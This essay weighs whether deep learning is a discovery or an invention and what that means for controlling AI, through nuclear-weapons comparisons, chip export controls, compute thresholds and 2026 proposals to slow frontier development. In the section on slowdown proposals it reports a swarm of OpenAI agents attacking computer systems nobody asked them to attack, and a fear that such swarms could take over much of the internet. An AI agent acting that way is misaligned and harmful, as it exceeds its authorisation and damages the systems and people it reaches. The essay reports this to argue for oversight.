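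Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by practice, is also hard to copy. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have no reason to do if they could learn everything from papers and the answers of rivals' models. Each has to find out for itself which settings work on its own machines and data. These experiments are hardest for companies with little compute, so a shortage of chips slows learning as well as building.

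Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though a big new idea could change that. It adds that many of the most important ideas, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute. This is some evidence against the discovery view but doesn't refute it, since a fact of nature can take a lot of compute to find.

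### Economic use

Most organisations that use AI will never build a leading model, so the obstacles to spreading its use differ from the obstacles to spreading the ability to build it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the use of AI will take decades to spread. They separate the invention of AI methods from three later stages, in which useful products are developed, first adopted and then spread through the economy. Methods can improve very quickly, while the later stages move only as fast as people and institutions adapt.

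Narayanan and Kapoor show with a medical example that good test results do not make a good product. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the prediction was of little use. When mistakes can kill, regulators and managers have good reason to move slowly, and developers learn what goes wrong only by gradually trying their products in real use.

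Even when a product works, an organisation may have to change to benefit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economist Paul David's history of electricity. For nearly forty years after the first power station, factories gained little from electric motors, because owners put them where the steam engine had been. The large gains came when owners redesigned the whole factory, putting a motor on each machine and arranging the machines in the order of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor find early signs of the same pattern in AI. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

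Some of the evidence since then supports them, including the small effect on employment and economic growth that Todd noted. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. These models can prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades, so the result is an example of the large gap between ability on tests and usefulness in a job.

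Other evidence points to faster change. Customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic $100 billion a year, and would be unlikely to spend that much on something they seldom used. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They did not find the broad job losses that would contradict Narayanan and Kapoor.

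Cost is also becoming less of an obstacle. In AISI's tests, one attempt at the simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to fifty times less. Open-weight models also let companies in countries with no AI industry use models that nobody there could have built.

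The comparison with electricity may also be too pessimistic. Factory owners had to pull down walls, but a company can add AI to computers it already has, and a model that works as an agent can adapt to the company's existing files and programs. That removes some of the delay, but people still have to settle who is liable when the agent makes a mistake, and hospitals still have to decide whether to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right so far about the speed of economic change, but less right about AI's abilities. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, but by Alexander's account it already has.

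Slow economic use of AI would not be evidence against the discovery view. Electromagnetism is clearly a fact of nature, and factories still took forty years to make good use of it.

AI companies face fewer obstacles to using AI. Their staff know the tools, they need no regulator's permission to use AI on their own code, and they have their best models before anyone else. 祁 suspects that American companies' use of their strongest models to build the next ones is becoming the main reason the American lead has grown. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains from using AI this way were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Rivals can copy a published method or train on a released model's answers, but they cannot use a model that its developer keeps for its own research.

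## What each view implies for controlling AI

People who hold the discovery view often conclude that nobody can control AI. Their argument has three steps:

1. Deep learning is a fact of nature.
2. Nobody can keep a fact of nature secret for long.
3. So nobody can decide who builds advanced AI, how fast or on what terms.

Rao reasons roughly this way. The evidence so far supports something like the first step, so it matters a lot whether the conclusion follows.

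### From a fact of nature to a loss of control

The first step is true of the scaling curve, which nobody is proposing to control. Governments worry about trained models, some of which can break into computer networks. A trained model exists only because somebody collected the data, paid for the chips and ran them for weeks or months.

The second step is right in the long run, but a fact can stay secret for years if few people have the equipment to observe it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives an example in *Knowing Machines*. In 1944, scientists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, found that plutonium from a reactor gave off far more stray neutrons than their earlier tiny samples, which ruled out their simplest design for a plutonium bomb. Anybody with reactor plutonium could have measured this, but nobody outside the project had any. The behaviour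 of a model trained with 10^26 operations is a similar fact, since only a few companies can afford to observe it.

Such secrets do leak or get rediscovered. The United States has never officially disclosed exactly how its hydrogen bomb works, yet four other countries are known to have gone from atomic to hydrogen bombs. Three of them did so in less time than the United States had taken.

The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that anyone who knows how to build a technology can build it. The chemistry of dynamite has been in textbooks for more than a century, and governments still license the people who make and store it. A government can often control a technology that needs a scarce ingredient or a plant too big to hide, even if many people know how it works.

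The invention view tempts people to make the reverse argument, that if deep learning is only an invention, its inventors could withhold it or society could give it up. Withholding has worked poorly so far. OpenAI's secrecy about its first reasoning model delayed DeepSeek by only a few months.

People can give up a technology without forgetting it, as an opinion piece from Common Dreams points out. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, wanted to dig seaports with nuclear explosions, and other physicists spent years on a rocket propelled by a series of them. Anyone can still read about these schemes, but nobody pursues them. However, people dropped them because they weren't useful, whereas AI has plenty of paying customers. A contingent origin doesn't make a technology easy to drop, either. English spelling is largely the result of historical accidents, and every attempt at thorough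 reform has failed.

A better version of the argument relies on regulation rather than on withholding anything. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others. Someone who holds the discovery view can agree with that.

### Nuclear weapons as a test case

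The discovery of nuclear fission spread quickly. In January 1939 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported from Berlin that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split. Niels Bohr carried the news to the United States that month. Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the physicist Merle Tuve promptly demonstrated the effect in Washington. Within weeks, physicists in Copenhagen, Paris, New York and Berkeley had also confirmed it.

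If facts of nature were uncontrollable in the way the argument claims, dozens of countries would have the bomb by now. Nine do.

Countries without nuclear weapons are not held back by ignorance of the basic design. Nautilus describes the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design.

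The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the material. A bomb needs either plutonium, which comes from reactors, or uranium rich in a rare isotope, which is very hard to separate because it is chemically almost identical to the common one. At the peak of construction, 45,000 people were building the American plutonium reactors. Plants on that scale are expensive and hard to hide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries have promised not to build the bomb and allow inspectors to check their nuclear material. Many of them have the industry to build one but have decided they are safer without it.

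### Can anyone uninvent the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that know-how is a further obstacle that people often overlook. They say building a bomb takes skills that nobody has managed to write down, so the skills disappear if the last people who practise them die without training successors. After a gap of perhaps two generations, a country with all the old blueprints would have to go through something like the original invention again.

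Their first evidence is that the founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing the bomb. Less than three years after the first plans, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on practical problems such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

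MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. By then designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the real explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They filled the gaps with judgment, which Dennis reports takes an excellent astrophysicist about ten years to acquire. At the height of the Cold War the United States had only about fifty people with that judgment.

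The third line of evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the atomic bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, gave it a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi note in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that Soviet physicists still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them compiled a manual from memory, but Britain's copy took five years. The British team never managed to stop the explosive charges from shrinking unevenly in their moulds, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China and spent several more years learning to make it work.

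These cases are less conclusive than they look because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and raise three further objections to their own argument.

Later builders of a nuclear bomb have the advantage of knowing that it is possible. French officials had doubted that any country but a superpower could build one, until Britain tested a bomb in 1952. Knowing that reasoning models were possible likewise helped the AI companies that followed OpenAI in building them. Bomb builders can also learn many of the skills elsewhere, for example in nuclear power stations or in companies that make shaped explosives for mining. Finally, every known bomb programme may have been more ambitious than necessary. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that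 someone with stolen plutonium could make a crude bomb with plastic explosive and steel mixing bowls. He later co-authored a more cautious analysis, and nobody is known to have tried to build such a bomb.

The writer Jonathan Schell held that the world can never erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. Foreign Policy In Focus contrasts this with a reply from another writer, Ford, that a country can find it terribly hard to relearn weapons design after a long break. Both can be right, because missing know-how is, as Dennis puts it, a "show slower" and not a show stopper.

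The nuclear case therefore shows that a technology based on a natural fact can still be controlled, but it offers little support for trying to control a technology by hiding its blueprints. Documents spread, while material, skill and the decisions of governments limited the spread of the bomb. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that lasting disarmament would mean dismantling the whole system that supports the weapons, including its materials, skills and institutions.

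### Where AI resembles the bomb

| | Nuclear weapons | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Advanced chips in very large numbers |
| Conspicuous plant | Reactors and enrichment plants | Large data centres and their power supply |
| Making a second copy | Takes as much material as the first | Takes a file transfer |
| Cost of reaching a fixed level | Falls slowly | Falls several-fold each year |
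| Civilian demand | For related materials and plant, seldom for the weapon | For the same chips and often the same models |

The top two rows list things that governments can monitor or restrict. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to conceal.

Copying is the most important difference. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a plan for the bomb, but it still had to build an industry to make one. A thief who takes a model's parameters has the finished product. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on an inexpensive one-terabyte drive. The thief still needs chips to run it, though far fewer than it took to train. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall the copies.

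Know-how is also a weaker barrier in AI than it was for the bomb. Training large models takes skill, and followers use a lot of compute to acquire it. But the field is growing, so these skills are in no danger of dying out, and developers are also building them into tools. Dennis describes how laboratories copying DNA in the 1980s each relied on one technician with "golden hands", until manufacturers built a machine that anybody could use. Much of AI training already runs on shared software, and capable models can now help write and repair the rest. People would have to stop training networks for decades to uninvent AI in the way MacKenzie and Spinardi imagine.

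### Trade secrecy and chip controls

A company that relies on trade secrecy is assuming the invention view, because a secret protects it for long only if rivals would not think of the same thing themselves. Even then, it is hard to keep secrets about something that other people know exists. In 1979 the United States Department of Energy sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article that guessed at how the hydrogen bomb works. The attempt failed, after drawing attention to the article and in effect confirming some of the guesses. Meanwhile, a student found a detailed report on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where somebody had put it by mistake.

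A company that sells access to a model also shows rivals that its method works and lets them query the model. It can hide more by keeping the model to itself, but then regulators know less too, which makes secrecy an awkward tool for public control.

Chip export controls depend on the discovery view, because they make sense only if every developer needs a lot of compute, whatever design it uses. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued along these lines in an essay on DeepSeek, which Willison summarizes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei wrote that new ideas keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of performance. An idea that doubles efficiency might let a developer reach 40 per cent on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million,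 or 60 per cent for $50 million instead of $100 million. A richer developer can use the same idea and stay ahead. He therefore saw DeepSeek's cheap V3 model as consistent with the trend and wanted to keep the controls.

Amodei (2026) still holds this view. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that over a decade of evidence supports the scaling laws, and he lists chip controls among the policies that keep options open. So someone can accept the scaling laws, the regularity at the centre of the discovery view, and still think governments can influence AI.

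The main objection to chip controls comes from the invention view. Developers short of chips have a strong incentive to look for a design that needs fewer, and the controls would lose most of their effect if they found one that worked better for them than for everyone else. Willison also points out that Amodei's essay never mentions that DeepSeek releases its models' parameters. Chip controls can't stop people from downloading a model, but they can limit how many copies a country runs at once, which matters more now that developers use models in large teams of agents.

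### Legal thresholds based on training compute

Some laws apply to a model only if its developer used more than a certain number of operations to train it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, uses a threshold of 10^26. Legislators like such thresholds because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

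The scaling law is what makes the number meaningful. If compute told us nothing about ability, a line at 10^25 would be as arbitrary as a line at a certain number of employees. But the line stays put while methods improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

10^26 / 6^t

after t years. That is 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two, so the ability slips below the European line in about 15 months. If efficiency only triples each year, it takes about 25 months.

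This has already happened. By Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10^25 covers GPT-5 but not Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is nearly as capable. A threshold of 10^26 would exclude both, along with most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, has the opposite complaint. In October 2026 a draft safety bill that he attributed to Anthropic was circulating in Congress, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. Sacks asked whether that was still the frontier and warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A rough calculation suggests he has a point. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^25 operations take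 about seven million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, they would cost $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

Both complaints are right, because the two sides want the compute threshold to serve different purposes. Legislators would have to raise it as the leading companies buy more compute if they wanted to cover only those companies, but lower it as methods improve if they wanted to cover every model with a given dangerous ability. No fixed number can do both. The threshold is more useful for deciding whom to examine than for deciding which models are dangerous, and an agency would need the power to revise it every year.

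Regulators could instead set the line at an ability, such as taking over a defended computer network. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Amodei considered both approaches and now prefers this one, because it rewards developers for making a model safer. Rising efficiency doesn't weaken such a line, but regulators need good tests, and they can't find out whether a model crosses the line until the model exists.

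### The 2026 proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including those of Kaplan and Pachocki. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then advance beyond anyone's understanding. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for the slowdown to begin immediately.

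In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, he wrote, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong, and researchers would have had no good use for the time. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

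His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone could verify it. At the end of November, Amodei turned this plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally, and let outsiders test them. The government could block a release or even a training run, a power Parekh calls close to a licence to train. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

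Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days and would otherwise use it at once to help develop the next one. A wait of 60 to 90 days would deprive researchers of the newest model's help for half to three quarters of each cycle, though they could still use the older one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, or 12 per cent of such a cycle. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, links the shorter wait to pressure on companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

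OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published proposals the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that they called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which companies would raise only after proving that their safeguards work. Parekh observes that Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the limits.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, and that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models businesses use. He had told CBS News in September that safety was the developers' responsibility and that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

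The point about fixed costs is sound. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $50 million. Legislators could exempt small companies, but as VandeHei and Allen point out, small models carry risks too, especially if anyone can download them and strip out their safeguards. Sacks's suspicion about motives is less decisive, because a rule can help Anthropic against its competitors and also reduce a danger to everyone. Whether it does reduce that danger has to be judged separately.

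Karpf distrusts Amodei's plans for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks the industry should not police itself. He agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote in September. Amodei partly addresses this objection in the November outline, where he writes that only a law can make every company comply. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen write that by early December there was still no new law or real enforcement.

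Talks between the United States and China have produced less so far. In September the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

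A serious agreement to control AI would need verification. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium. AI inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they would also have to check what the chips were doing, because the same chips can switch within a day from running models for customers to training a new one.

### Delay and prevention

Most of these tools delay the spread of AI, and people misunderstand each other when one side calls that delay control and the other calls it failure. How much time a slowdown gains depends on who joins it. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI could be ahead within weeks, since the two companies proved the same theorems in the same month. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers might catch up in four to eight months, which is how far behind most estimates put them. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, so he needs either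 China to slow down as well or chip controls to widen the gap, and his plan includes both.

Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down, so they might take somewhat longer to catch up than the measured lag implies. That would be good news for Amodei, but it depends on the part of progress that spreads by copying, which the invention view describes best. If followers can find the next steps without help, as the discovery view predicts, they would catch up in about the time the measured lag implies.

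Delay can become prevention if something else changes in the meantime. Iraq's nuclear programme began in the mid-1970s, lost a reactor to an Israeli air raid in 1981 and was short of skilled people throughout. No single obstacle stopped the programme, but together they delayed it enough that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when it lost the Gulf War and international inspectors dismantled the programme.

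That is harder to repeat with AI because costs are falling. With efficiency rising sixfold a year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost less than $5 million to match in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. At a threefold rate, it would cost $37 million. A government could keep a given level of ability scarce for a while, but keeping it scarce for decades would require ever more intrusive controls. This is true whether the cheaper methods come from inventors' luck or from a regularity that everyone will find. Either way, a developer also can't take back a model it has released.

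Control over the newest and most capable models could last longer. Training them has so far taken more compute than almost anyone can buy, so a government that can restrict the supply of chips or inspect large data centres has some power over the developers. Someone who holds the discovery view has reason to expect that such models will keep needing this much compute, since the scaling law applies to every developer. Someone who holds the invention view has more reason to worry that a new design will let a small group train one without a large data centre. Neither can rule that out, so regulators who rely on controlling chips also need a way to find out what models can do.

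The time gained is useful only if people use it. When a dangerous hacking ability first appears in one company's unreleased model, for example, other organisations have perhaps half a year to fix their software before an open-weight model has the same ability. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for making those fixes.
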